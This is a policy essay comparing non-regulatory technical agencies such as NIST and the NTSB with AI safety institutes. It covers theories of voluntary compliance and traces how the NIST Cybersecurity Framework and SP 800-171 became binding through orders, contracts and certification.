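# How technical agencies without regulatory powers have influenced industry, and what this shows about AI safety institutes

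## What a technical agency without regulatory powers is, and how AI safety institutes fit the description

A technical agency without regulatory powers is a public body that measures, tests, investigates or advises, but cannot make binding rules for companies or punish those who ignore it. Governments have run such bodies for more than a century. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, develops measurement methods and technical standards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised the US Congress on science and technology until Congress closed it in 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses climate research for governments.

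AI safety institutes are recent agencies of this kind. They are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, and nearly all of them depend on the consent of the companies whose models they test. Defenders of this arrangement often cite the older agencies as proof that an agency can change an industry without being able to compel it. How well the older agencies' record supports this argument depends on details that its defenders tend to leave out, starting with the powers each agency actually had.

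### The five regulatory powers

A full regulator has five legal powers. It can make binding rules, such as a minimum strength for car seat belts. It can demand information that a company would rather keep private. It can inspect premises and products without the company's consent. It can halt an activity, for instance by grounding a type of aircraft. It can also punish, usually with a fine or the loss of a licence.

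Car safety shows what regulatory powers add to testing. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the US road safety regulator crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. A bad crash result can therefore lead to a rule for every carmaker. The US government also tests AI models, but developers cooperate voluntarily and decide for themselves what to do about a bad result.

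The table lists the powers that six bodies hold, or held, over private companies. It leaves out the powers of a parent department or another regulator. AISI is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, and "the US institute" is its counterpart within NIST.

| Body | Make binding rules | Demand information | Inspect | Halt | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | No | Only after building failures | Only after building failures | No | No |
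| NTSB | No | Yes, after accidents | Yes, after accidents | No | No |
| OTA (closed 1995) | No | Yes, through its board | No | No | No |
| IPCC | No | No | No | No | No |
| AISI | No | No | No | No | No |
| US institute | No | No | No | No | No |

Agencies without regulatory powers differ in how much legal power they have. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, and its investigators can enter an accident site and examine the wreckage. The OTA's governing board of senators and representatives could issue a subpoena by majority vote. Even NIST has a narrow power to subpoena evidence when its teams investigate building failures, under a law Congress passed in 2002 after the World Trade Center collapsed. None of these bodies could order a company to act on their findings.

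This difference in degree is large for the AI institutes. An accident investigator who can take possession of a flight recorder does not need the airline's goodwill to learn what happened. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill. NTSB successes that depended on compulsory access to evidence are therefore weaker support for AISI than they first appear.

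British MPs have made much the same complaint about the present arrangement. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, describes AISI's work as invaluable and adds that AISI "is not a regulator". The committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. It lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers over model access, of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt deployment. These three gaps correspond to empty cells in AISI's row.

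The British government may gain some regulatory powers over AI companies. On 12 October 2026 it said it would use a cybersecurity bill then before parliament to consider how serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A week later it tabled an amendment, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith, a critic of the clause, reads it as a broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse (*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). On that reading, the powers would belong to the government, and AISI might not get to use them.

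### What AI safety institutes do

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce on large AI models started that April. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as a group with a common design: they are technical bodies inside government, they focus on the safety of advanced AI rather than on AI policy in general, and they have no regulatory powers.

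An AI safety institute's main work is testing. It gives a model tasks to find out what the model can do and how it behaves, with particular attention to dangerous abilities. AISI's early tests, for example, covered whether a model could help with cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, or carry out long sequences of actions by itself in ways that people would find hard to control. The testers also tried to get past models' safeguards through prompting.

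Araujo and colleagues group the institutes' work other than testing into research, standards and cooperation. Research includes work on better test methods and on the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Standards work produces voluntary guidance for developers. An early example from the United States was a draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. Cooperation covers exchange between governments, including an international network of institutes that share methods and results.

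The institutes differ a good deal in what they take on, and they also differ in size. Japan's institute said at the outset that it would do no research and development of its own and would draw on its partners' work. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to parliament (Narayan, 2026). The US institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget according to ABC News.

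By October 2024 seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or something close to one: the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reported that India was then consulting on its own. India has since announced one, as have South Korea and Australia. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten countries besides the United Kingdom. The number depends on what counts as an institute, since some governments gave the role to an existing research centre. China has its own AI safety network, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in it in 2024.

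The US institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). In September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the institute then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

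The second change barely affected the US institute's official tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's web page, repeats most of the 2025 list with the new term in place of the old one. The institute is to help industry develop voluntary standards, to sign voluntary agreements with developers, and to lead tests for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Although it has no regulatory powers itself, it is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

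Araujo and colleagues see practical advantages for a government in setting up a safety body without these powers. A body that cannot fine anyone needs fewer procedures to ensure fairness, so it can stay small and hire specialists. It also attracts less political opposition in an economically important industry. These are reasonable arguments that such an institute is easier to build and run, but they do not show that developers will act on its findings.

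The European Union's AI Office, which the European Commission launched in early 2024, resembles an AI safety institute in that it has a unit for AI safety, plans evaluations of general-purpose models, and represents the EU in the international network. But it also enforces the EU AI Act. Under that act the Commission, working through the AI Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. It can also require the developer to withdraw the model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Araujo and colleagues leave the office out of their first group because of these powers. It is more useful as a contrast with AISI and the US institute than as another example of a technical agency without regulatory powers.

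### Influence without compulsion

A body that cannot compel anyone may still matter, and there are two outcomes worth keeping apart.

A standard or recommendation is *de facto binding* when it is voluntary on paper but hard to ignore in practice, because laws, contracts, insurers or courts rely on it. For example, no general British law obliges homeowners to fit a lock that meets BS 3621, and the British Standards Institution, which publishes the standard, does not force them to. But many home insurers ask for such a lock, and may refuse a burglary claim if the homeowner has fitted one that doesn't meet the standard.

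*Agenda-setting* means changing which problems decision-makers take up, without settling what they decide. In 1964 an advisory committee reported to the US Surgeon General, who had no authority over cigarettes, that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee called for remedial action but did not say which action. Congress took up the question and in 1965 required a warning label on cigarette packs, though it could have restricted advertising instead or done nothing.

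An advocate who cites a precedent for AI safety institutes should say which of these outcomes it is a precedent for. A body can be very good at alerting politicians to a danger and still have almost no effect on what companies do in the next month. Such a delay could matter a great deal for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### How a past case can count as evidence

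One clear success shows that an agency without regulatory powers can change an industry, but not that a new agency probably will. Judging that requires some idea of what companies would have done anyway. A manufacturer may adopt an agency's advice because it had already planned the change, or because a regulator was about to impose it. In either case, the agency can get credit for a change it did not cause. The more useful cases allow a comparison, such as between companies' conduct before and after a test began, or between firms that the agency examined and firms that it did not.

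The main danger in drawing lessons from past cases is that people remember the bodies that succeeded and forget most of the others. Suppose governments had created forty such advisory bodies, of which five changed an industry and thirty-five published reports that nobody used. Someone who knew only the five would conclude that the model always works, when the true success rate was one in eight. These numbers are invented and the real total is unknown, but short-lived public bodies are not rare. In a single review in October 2010, the British government announced that it would abolish 192 public bodies, many of them advisory committees, and few people outside their fields would recognise their names today.

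The bias toward remembered cases can't be fully removed. Including the OTA, which Congress closed, helps a little, but its closure is famous, so it is a remembered case too. It probably helps more to look for advice from the successful agencies that nobody took. An agency with a celebrated record may have made many recommendations that companies refused, and those refusals are as informative as the successes.

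Four questions make the older cases comparable with each other and with the AI institutes.

**What powers did the body hold?** The table summarizes these, but a power can matter even if the body rarely uses it. A company that knows the body could subpoena its records may hand them over when asked, which will look like voluntary cooperation.

**Who compelled companies to act on the agency's work?** Often a legislature wrote the agency's standard into law, a customer put it into a contract, or a regulator acted on the agency's recommendation. Araujo and colleagues think that something similar already helps the AI institutes, since a company that refuses access to its models risks stronger government enforcement later. If an older agency succeeded because of such outside pressure, its case supports combining an institute with a law or a demanding buyer, but is much weaker evidence that an institute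 would succeed alone.

A redesigned part, a lower error rate or a delayed release is better evidence that a company changed its conduct than praise, signatures or citations. A company can endorse a guideline, publish a policy that quotes it and go on building the product as before.

**Did the body keep its independence and survive?** These goals can conflict, because a body may survive by telling its funders or its industry what they want to hear. Iyer reports a similar worry about the AI institutes, which need good relations with the companies they test. Pressure can also come from government. By November 2026 the US institute had no permanent director, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Its legal basis was also weak. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House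 science committee advanced a bill in June to write the institute into law. A statute makes an agency harder to close, but the OTA was closed despite having one.

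## Why companies might follow a body that cannot compel them: the theory

Economists, lawyers and political scientists have proposed several reasons why a company might follow an agency that cannot punish it. In most, the pressure comes from someone else, such as a customer, a court or a legislature that might act. The theory of expert authority is the only one in which companies follow the agency mainly because of its knowledge.

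### Requirements written by someone else

The most direct route is incorporation by reference, in which a law, rule or contract requires compliance with a document written by another body. For example, the National Fire Protection Association, a private non-profit, writes the US National Electrical Code but has no power to enforce it. Most US states have adopted the code into law, so an electrician who ignores it can fail an inspection.

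A large buyer can do the same by contract, without legislation. If a government department buys only from suppliers that follow a standard, a company that wants its business has to comply. The company may then apply the standard to all its products, because keeping two sets of procedures costs more than one.

This route works only if the document is precise enough for an inspector or buyer to check compliance, and if they do check. The requirement also tends to stay fixed when the document is revised. For example, a US federal regulation that incorporates a document covers only the named edition, and later revisions do not apply until the regulator amends the regulation. This delay is a small problem for wiring but a larger one for a technology that changes every few months.

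If a standard succeeds because of a requirement, companies that face the requirement should adopt the standard more often than similar companies that do not.

### Liability

A published standard can also influence companies through the courts. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to meet the standard of care, which is the care a reasonable firm would have taken. Judges and juries rarely know how a careful chemical plant or software company operates, so lawyers offer published standards as evidence.

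Evidence that a firm followed or ignored a voluntary standard is seldom conclusive in court. A firm that ignored the standard may persuade the court that its own precautions were just as good, and following common industry practice may not protect a firm from liability. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tug companies did not supply radios either. Legislatures can give a standard more weight, as some US states have done by passing safe-harbour statutes, which provide a legal defence to firms that followed a named standard.

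The incentive is weaker when companies cannot predict what a court will expect. Tschider (2023), in *Locking Down "Reasonable" Cybersecurity Duty*, argues that lawyers cannot confidently tell their clients how to avoid liability in cybersecurity. She proposes that courts judge a company's duty in two parts, a static part based on industry practice and a dynamic part based on the risks of the particular situation. Under her approach, a published standard would help a company with the static part, but one facing unusual risks would have to do more.

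Some scholars would go further and make companies strictly liable for cyberattacks, however careful they had been. Tschider takes no side on this. Under strict liability, showing compliance with a standard would have no legal value, so a company would have reason to follow the standard only if doing so prevented attacks.

Liability also depends on victims being able to find out what went wrong and afford to sue. Companies usually keep their security practices confidential, so customers and shareholders know little beforehand about how careful a company is. If companies that nobody could realistically sue adopted a standard as readily as other companies did, liability would be a poor explanation for the standard's success.

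### A worked example of adoption

A hypothetical company shows how these pressures combine. Following a voluntary standard would cost it $2 million. The company sees a 15% chance that customers will require the standard in contracts worth $10 million in profit, so compliance is worth 0.15 × $10 million, or $1.5 million, in expected profit. It also expects compliance to reduce its chance of losing a $12 million lawsuit by five percentage points, which is worth 0.05 × $12 million, or $0.6 million. Lower insurance premiums would save another $0.1 million. The expected gains total $2.2 million, which is more than the cost, so the company adopts the standard.

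The gain is only $0.7 million without the contracts, and $1.6 million with the contracts but no lawsuit risk. Neither is enough for the company to adopt, so it needs both reasons. Even then the decision is close. With the other gains unchanged, the company stops adopting if the chance of a contract requirement falls below 13%.

The contract and insurance gains depend on showing compliance, so the company can collect them even if its product becomes no safer. Suppose nobody checks, and paperwork resembling compliance costs $0.3 million. Even if a court would reject the paperwork, leaving the company with none of the liability gain, the company comes out $1.3 million ahead, compared with $0.2 million for real compliance.

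### Acting early to forestall a law

A company may also act voluntarily because it fears a law. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled agreements between regulators and polluters in which the threat of legislation gives the polluter a reason to take part. If a law would cost a company $10 million and the company thinks the law has a 30% chance of passing, the expected cost is $3 million. The company should then accept any voluntary measure that removes the threat for less than that. If the chance falls to 5%, the company will spend no more than $0.5 million.

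Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies can keep consumers from campaigning for a law by voluntarily giving them part of what it would bring. Consumers have to spend time and money to organise politically, and they will do so only if they expect a law to be worth the effort. As an invented example, if a law would be worth $8 million to consumers and organising would cost them $5 million, companies need to provide a little over $3 million of the benefit to make the remaining gain too small to justify a campaign. Consumers then get part of the benefit without paying for a campaign, but less protection than the law would have given them.

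Maxwell and colleagues also looked for this effect in data on releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by growth in the membership of conservation groups, and found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their releases. This is evidence that companies respond to political pressure, but the measure is indirect. People who join conservation groups may also boycott polluters or complain to local newspapers, and companies might be responding to that instead.

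One difficulty with the theory is that a law threatens a whole industry, while each company pays for its own voluntary measures. A company might leave the effort to its competitors and still avoid the law. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax. They found that some firms still have reason to take part. So the theory can accommodate an industry in which several companies cooperate with an agency and others do not.

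However, the existence of a voluntary programme does not show that companies face a threat. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) analyses programmes in which government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity. It argues that these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. Companies may join such a programme for the benefits alone. Performance Track, a US Environmental Protection Agency programme, rewarded members with less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits (Innes and Sam, 2008).

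The two accounts differ on what happens when a threatened law is defeated. If companies were acting to forestall it, their efforts should slacken. If they carry on as before at similar cost, something else was probably motivating them. This matters for an AI safety institute because only the legislature can maintain the threat of a law. The institute can define the voluntary measures and report on whether companies took them.

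### Publishing results

Companies may also reveal how good their products are without the threat of a law. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why, using the example of a seller of closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can stay silent but cannot lie. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers infer that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, buyers infer that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

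Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold some or all of his data about a product but cannot falsify it. Buyers assume the worst about whatever he withholds, so his best strategy is to disclose everything.

A technical agency can help by supplying a test that people can use to check companies' claims. Grossman points out that anyone can weigh a diamond, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to verify. A company's claim that its product is safe is more like the doctor's claim until someone defines how to measure safety.

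A hypothetical example shows how disclosure spreads. An agency tests products from four firms, which score 90, 70, 50 and 30. Buyers know that all four took the test, and at first they assume that any firm that stays silent has the average score of 60. The firms with 90 and 70 publish because their scores are higher than that. Buyers now know that only the two weaker firms are silent, so they expect a silent firm to score 40. The firm with 50 then gains by publishing. Only the firm with 30 is still silent, so buyers can infer its score.

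The process can stop early if publishing is costly. Suppose that taking the test and explaining the result costs each firm as much as it would gain from 15 extra points. The firm with 90 still publishes at once. The firm with 70 would gain only ten points at first, so it waits until the first firm has published and the average of the silent firms has fallen to 50. Once it publishes too, that average falls to 40. The firm with 50 would gain only ten points, so it stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from the firm with 30. If the cost exceeds the value of 30 points, no firm publishes. Grossman notes that in such cases the market can fall into the "lemons" problem, in which good products sell for the same price as bad ones. Sellers can sometimes avoid this by offering a warranty, since it is easier to verify that a car broke down than that the manufacturer built it well.

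Noise in the test also weakens the incentive to publish. If the same product might score 50 one week and 70 the next, sensible buyers discount every published score. Suppose they count a published 70 as only 65. In the first round, the firm with 70 then gains five points by publishing instead of ten, so a smaller cost is enough to deter it. A firm might also repeat the test in private and publish only its best result.

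Disclosure also breaks down when buyers do not know which firms took the test. If the market also includes four untested firms whose products would average 60, then after the firms with 90 and 70 publish, the silent group consists of these four and the firms with 50 and 30. Its average is about 53. The firm with 50 now looks better by saying nothing, and the firm with 30 can pass for one that was never tested. Milgrom avoided this problem by assuming that buyers can detect when a seller is withholding something.

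In a version of his model where buyers can take in only a limited number of results, the salesman reports the most favourable ones and leaves out the rest. A company that chooses which of its many test results to advertise is in much the same position. An agency can avoid most of these problems by choosing the tests and publishing every score itself, as in crash-test ratings for cars.

Even full disclosure may leave products unchanged. Grossman takes quality as given and asks only whether buyers will learn it. The firm that scored 30 will improve its product only if a higher score would bring in more than the improvement costs, which requires buyers who care about what the test measures. If buyers kept paying the same for low-scoring products after seeing the scores, or if good performers often kept their results private, the theory would describe the market poorly.

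### Expert authority

Sometimes people follow technical advice because they believe it. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, developed this idea for governments. He studied "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, ways of judging evidence and a policy project. He argued that they have most influence when leaders are uncertain, often after a crisis or a surprising discovery. Uncertain leaders may not know which policy serves their interests, so the experts can affect leaders' goals as well as how they pursue them.

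Haas acknowledges a rival view that leaders accept only the advice that serves aims they already had. They may also consult experts to justify a decision, or to have someone to blame if it fails. He replies that advisers called in for political reasons sometimes push policy in a direction the leaders did not plan. But he accepts that political power limits what experts can achieve. In one of his cases, the planning of the international economy after the Second World War, experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict.

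The studies that Haas introduced tried to separate expert influence from politics by comparing countries where an expert group was active with countries where it was not, and by comparing one country's policy at different times. These comparisons are sensible, but later researchers have underused the idea of epistemic communities. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, concludes that the idea has changed little since 1992 and that most of the research consists of single case studies about scientists. This research therefore gives only weak support to a general claim about when experts prevail.

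Being right is not enough to give experts influence. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied programmes that supply scientific information to decision-makers, including El Niño forecasts and fisheries advice. They argue that information needs three qualities in the eyes of its users:

- **Salience** means that it is relevant to a choice the users face and arrives in time.
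- **Credibility** means that they find it technically sound.
- **Legitimacy** means that they think the process behind it was fair and took account of their concerns.

In their view, a serious lack of any one of these can make an effort fail. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, went largely unused because it answered questions that interested its authors more than the governments it was meant for. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a later article, claims only that efforts are more likely to succeed when they strengthen all three together.

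The three qualities can also conflict. Cash and colleagues observe that working closely with decision-makers helps experts ask useful questions but can make their answers look politically biased. Similarly, if an agency designs its tests with the companies it examines, the companies may find the results more useful, but outsiders may trust the results less.

Both theories were developed mainly to explain public decisions, so they need some adapting to apply to companies. A minister who accepts that a chemical is dangerous can propose a ban, but an engineer who accepts the same finding may still have to persuade a manager to give up a profitable product. Expert authority should therefore influence companies most when following the advice costs the company little or when the advice reveals a fault that the company itself wants to fix.

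Researchers can also apply the theory circularly. If they call advice credible because people followed it, and not credible because people ignored it, no case can contradict the theory. To test the theory fairly, they need to rate the advice before looking at the outcome. If intended users repeatedly ignored advice they had rated highly on all three qualities, that would be evidence against the theory.

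### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms predict different patterns in the record of the older agencies, both in when companies act and in which companies respond most.

| Mechanism | When companies should act | Which companies should respond most |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | Near the date of the requirement | Those covered by the law or contract |
| Liability | When lawsuits start to look likely | Those that victims can identify and sue |
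| Forestalling a law | While a law looks likely but has not passed | Those that the law would cost most |
| Disclosure | Once buyers can compare results | High scorers publish first, and low scorers improve if they are losing sales |
| Expert authority | After a crisis or a new finding | Those unsure about the risk and able to reduce it cheaply |

Timing is only a rough guide, because a company may prepare for a requirement long before it takes effect. It also helps to look at what happened when the outside pressure ended. A company that followed a standard only to keep a contract should lose interest when the contract ends, while one that was persuaded by the advice has no such reason to stop.

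If costs and outside pressure explain most of what companies do, companies should mostly refuse expensive recommendations that no customer, court or regulator supports, even when the evidence is good. If expert authority is strong, they should often follow the ones with good evidence.

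## Laws, contracts and audits: how the NIST Cybersecurity Framework became a requirement

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014 as voluntary guidance for organisations that run essential services such as power, water and banking. Over the next decade a president, several regulators and a handful of state legislatures gave it legal force, which NIST had no power to do. Dated documents record each step from guidance to obligation, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone's computers became safer.

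### What the framework contains

The framework sorts the work of protecting an organisation's computers into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A water company, for example, has to know which computers control its pumps (identify), limit who can log in to them (protect), notice an intruder (detect), contain the intrusion (respond) and get the pumps working normally again (recover). The 2018 edition divides these functions into 23 categories and 108 subcategories, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

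Each subcategory describes an outcome and leaves the method open. For example, one subcategory is that staff analyse suspicious events to understand what the attackers targeted and how. The framework does not prescribe software or a time limit for this, and it refers readers to other standards for detailed methods.

An organisation writes a "current profile", which lists the outcomes it already achieves, and then a "target profile", which lists the outcomes it wants. It then plans the work needed to get from one to the other. The framework also has four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", that describe how systematically an organisation manages its risks. An organisation in the lowest tier mostly reacts to problems as they come up.

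The framework therefore has no pass mark. A small manufacturer might aim for 40 of the 108 outcomes and a large bank for 100, and both could truthfully say that they use the framework. In 2016 staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, told businesses that there was really no such thing as complying with it. NIST kept this design in version 2.0, published in 2024. The new version was written for organisations of every kind and added a sixth function, "govern", which covers who in an organisation is responsible for security decisions.

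The flexibility makes the framework easy for companies to accept, but hard for a legislature or a buyer to enforce.

### How NIST wrote it

Congress considered several bills on the security of critical infrastructure in 2011 and 2012 but passed none of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014). President Obama responded with an executive order, which he signed on 12 February 2013. The White House's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) gave NIST 240 days to produce a preliminary version of the framework and a year to produce the final one.

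Obama's order also required NIST to use voluntary standards and industry practice "to the fullest extent possible", favour no particular technology, and hold an open public review. NIST asked for written comments and held five public workshops in different cities during 2013. The resulting framework was largely an organised guide to what well-prepared companies were already doing. The White House's *Cybersecurity* page on the order acknowledged that some private companies already had strong controls. For these companies, adopting the framework may have meant little more than describing their existing work in its terms.

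The order called the programme voluntary, but it also prepared ways to encourage or require companies to use the framework. It directed officials to design incentives for participating companies. The Defense Department and the agency that manages federal purchasing had to advise on putting security standards into government contracts. Regulators received no new powers, but they had to report whether they already had clear authority to set requirements based on the framework, and to propose action if their existing rules were too weak.

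A company that attended the workshops could therefore expect that a regulator might one day use the framework. This resembles the threat of legislation that Segerson and Miceli modelled. But in May 2014 the White House announced that executive-branch regulators considered their existing rules, together with voluntary efforts, sufficient. If companies had been acting mainly to prevent new rules, their interest should have weakened after that, but nobody collected the yearly figures on use that would show whether it did. NIST had counted about 1.6 million downloads by October 2021, but downloading the framework is free and doesn't commit a company to using it.

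### Orders and regulators' rules

The federal government was the first to face a clear obligation to use the framework. In Executive Order 13800, signed on 11 May 2017, President Trump directed that "each agency head shall use" it to manage cybersecurity risk, and gave agencies 90 days to report on their risks. MeriTalk, a trade news outlet, noted that the order made a previously voluntary document mandatory for agencies, and quoted the president's homeland security adviser as saying that departments would now "practice what we preach". The Congressional Research Service pointed out that an earlier law already made agency heads responsible for the security of their computers.

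The order was slow to produce results, even though the agencies were under the direct authority of the president who gave it. By May 2018, officials had assessed 96 agencies and rated 71 of them at risk or at high risk, in part because they had not adopted elements of the framework.

Private companies encountered the framework through their regulators, usually in a weaker form. In 2015 the federal banking regulators issued a self-assessment tool for banks that cross-referenced the framework. They withdrew the tool in August 2025 and pointed banks to version 2.0 of the framework, among other resources. New York's financial regulator went further in 2017 with a binding regulation. The banks and insurers it covers must have a programme that identifies risks, defends against attacks, detects them, responds to them and recovers from them. These functions are nearly the same as those listed in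 the framework, though the regulation does not require companies to use the framework itself.

In health care, Congress rewards organisations that use such standards. A law of January 2021 requires the Department of Health and Human Services to consider an organisation's "recognized security practices" when it decides on penalties for failing to protect patients' data, if the organisation can show that the practices were in place for at least the previous 12 months. These practices include the standards that NIST develops under the statute behind the framework. Hospitals don't have to adopt the standards, but doing so may reduce a fine.

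### Safe harbours, insurers and customers

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, was the first state law to offer companies protection from lawsuits in exchange for following a cybersecurity framework. A company that suffers a data breach has a defence against negligence and similar claims if it had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms to an industry recognized cybersecurity framework". The act names the NIST framework, SP 800-171 (another NIST document, used in defence contracts) and several alternatives, including a family of international standards. When NIST revises a document, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

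The Ohio legislature said explicitly that it was not creating a minimum standard. A company without such a programme breaks no law, and a victim still has to prove negligence. A company that wants the defence has to prove that it qualifies, which may be difficult because "reasonably conforms" is a vague test to apply to a document with no pass mark. Tschider's complaint that lawyers cannot confidently tell clients how to avoid liability therefore still partly applies in Ohio. The defence also does not cover claims for breach of contract, which people often add to lawsuits about lost data.

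Other states copied the idea with variations. Utah passed a similar defence in 2021, and Iowa did in 2023. Connecticut's 2021 law protects companies only from punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. Texas limited its 2025 law to businesses with fewer than 250 employees and set easier conditions for the smallest, which need little more than a password policy and staff training. Florida's legislature passed a safe harbour too, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

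These laws increase what a company gains in court by following a standard, but it is unclear whether they have changed many companies' decisions. Researchers could test this by comparing companies in Ohio with similar companies in neighbouring states before and after 2018, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

Insurers and customers are the other two commonly mentioned sources of pressure. On their application forms, insurers tend to ask about particular precautions, such as requiring staff to give a second proof of identity to log in and keeping backups offline. Many of these precautions also appear in the framework, but asking about them is not the same as requiring the framework. Large companies often send suppliers security questionnaires organised around the framework's functions, and a supplier that can't answer may lose the sale. These contracts are mostly private, so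 nobody can say how many contain a real obligation to use the framework.

### Special Publication 800-171 and the defence contractors

The stronger case of a NIST document becoming compulsory is Special Publication 800-171, first published in 2015. It applies to companies that hold "controlled unclassified information", which is government information that is not secret but that a law or policy requires them to protect, such as technical drawings of a military part. The edition that now applies to defence contractors contains 110 requirements. An assessor can check most of them by direct observation, for example by seeing whether users need two proofs of identity to reach the network.

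The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, made the document binding through its contracts. Clause 252.204-7012 gave contractors until the end of 2017 to implement the requirements and obliged them to pass the clause on to subcontractors who handle the same information. GAO reports that by June 2020 about 95% of the department's contracts contained the clause, excluding purchases of ordinary commercial products. A company that did not want to follow NIST's advice could stop selling to the Pentagon, but many contractors would have had to close if they did.

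The contracts have also fallen behind the standard, a common problem with incorporation by reference. NIST published a third revision of the document in May 2024. A few days earlier, the Pentagon had told its contracting officers to keep using the second, and it still uses that version in 2026. This gave contractors more time to prepare, but it also kept them working to requirements that NIST had already replaced.

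For the first few years, the government relied almost entirely on the contractors' word. Companies accepted the clause by signing the contract, and usually nobody checked whether they complied. In July 2019 the Pentagon's Inspector General, its internal auditor, reported that the department did not consistently track whether contractors had implemented the rules. The auditors also found contractors without basic protections such as strong passwords. The 95% figure measures only how often officials put the clause into contracts, not whether companies followed it.

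From late 2020, contractors had to calculate a score and enter it in a government database. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on the requirement's importance, so the worst possible score is −203. The Pentagon could use the scores to compare contractors, but companies could misreport them.

Prosecutors used the False Claims Act to pursue some companies that filed false reports. Under this law, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money is liable for up to three times the loss, plus penalties. The law also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, which gives employees who know that a report is false a financial reason to come forward. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a case brought by its former head of cybersecurity.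 In 2025 the defence company RTX and a buyer of one of its businesses paid $8.4 million over similar allegations.

A contractor's reported score could be far from accurate. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but in July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142. It did not correct its score in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

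Settlements of this kind prove that some self-reports were badly wrong, but they don't show what share were, because they come mostly from companies where an insider knew about the problem and was willing to sue. Their number might also rise either because contractors became less honest or because lawyers became more interested in such cases.

### Certification, and its suspension in 2026

To address unreliable self-reports, the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in early 2020. It mostly kept NIST's requirements and added a way to verify them. Companies with only basic contract information would keep assessing themselves against 15 simple requirements. Most companies with controlled information would need an outside assessor to check all 110 of NIST's requirements every three years. Greenberg Traurig (2025), a law firm, reported that at this level the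 Pentagon expected 35% of the defence industry to need an outside assessment and only 2% to be able to assess themselves.

Turning the announcement into contract terms took more than five years. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Defense Companies Accelerate CMMC Level 2 Certifications as DoW Continues Three-Year Rollout*, the Pentagon published the final contracting rule on 10 September 2025, and it took effect two months later. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessment, and the second phase, which involves outside assessors, was due to begin on 10 November 2026.

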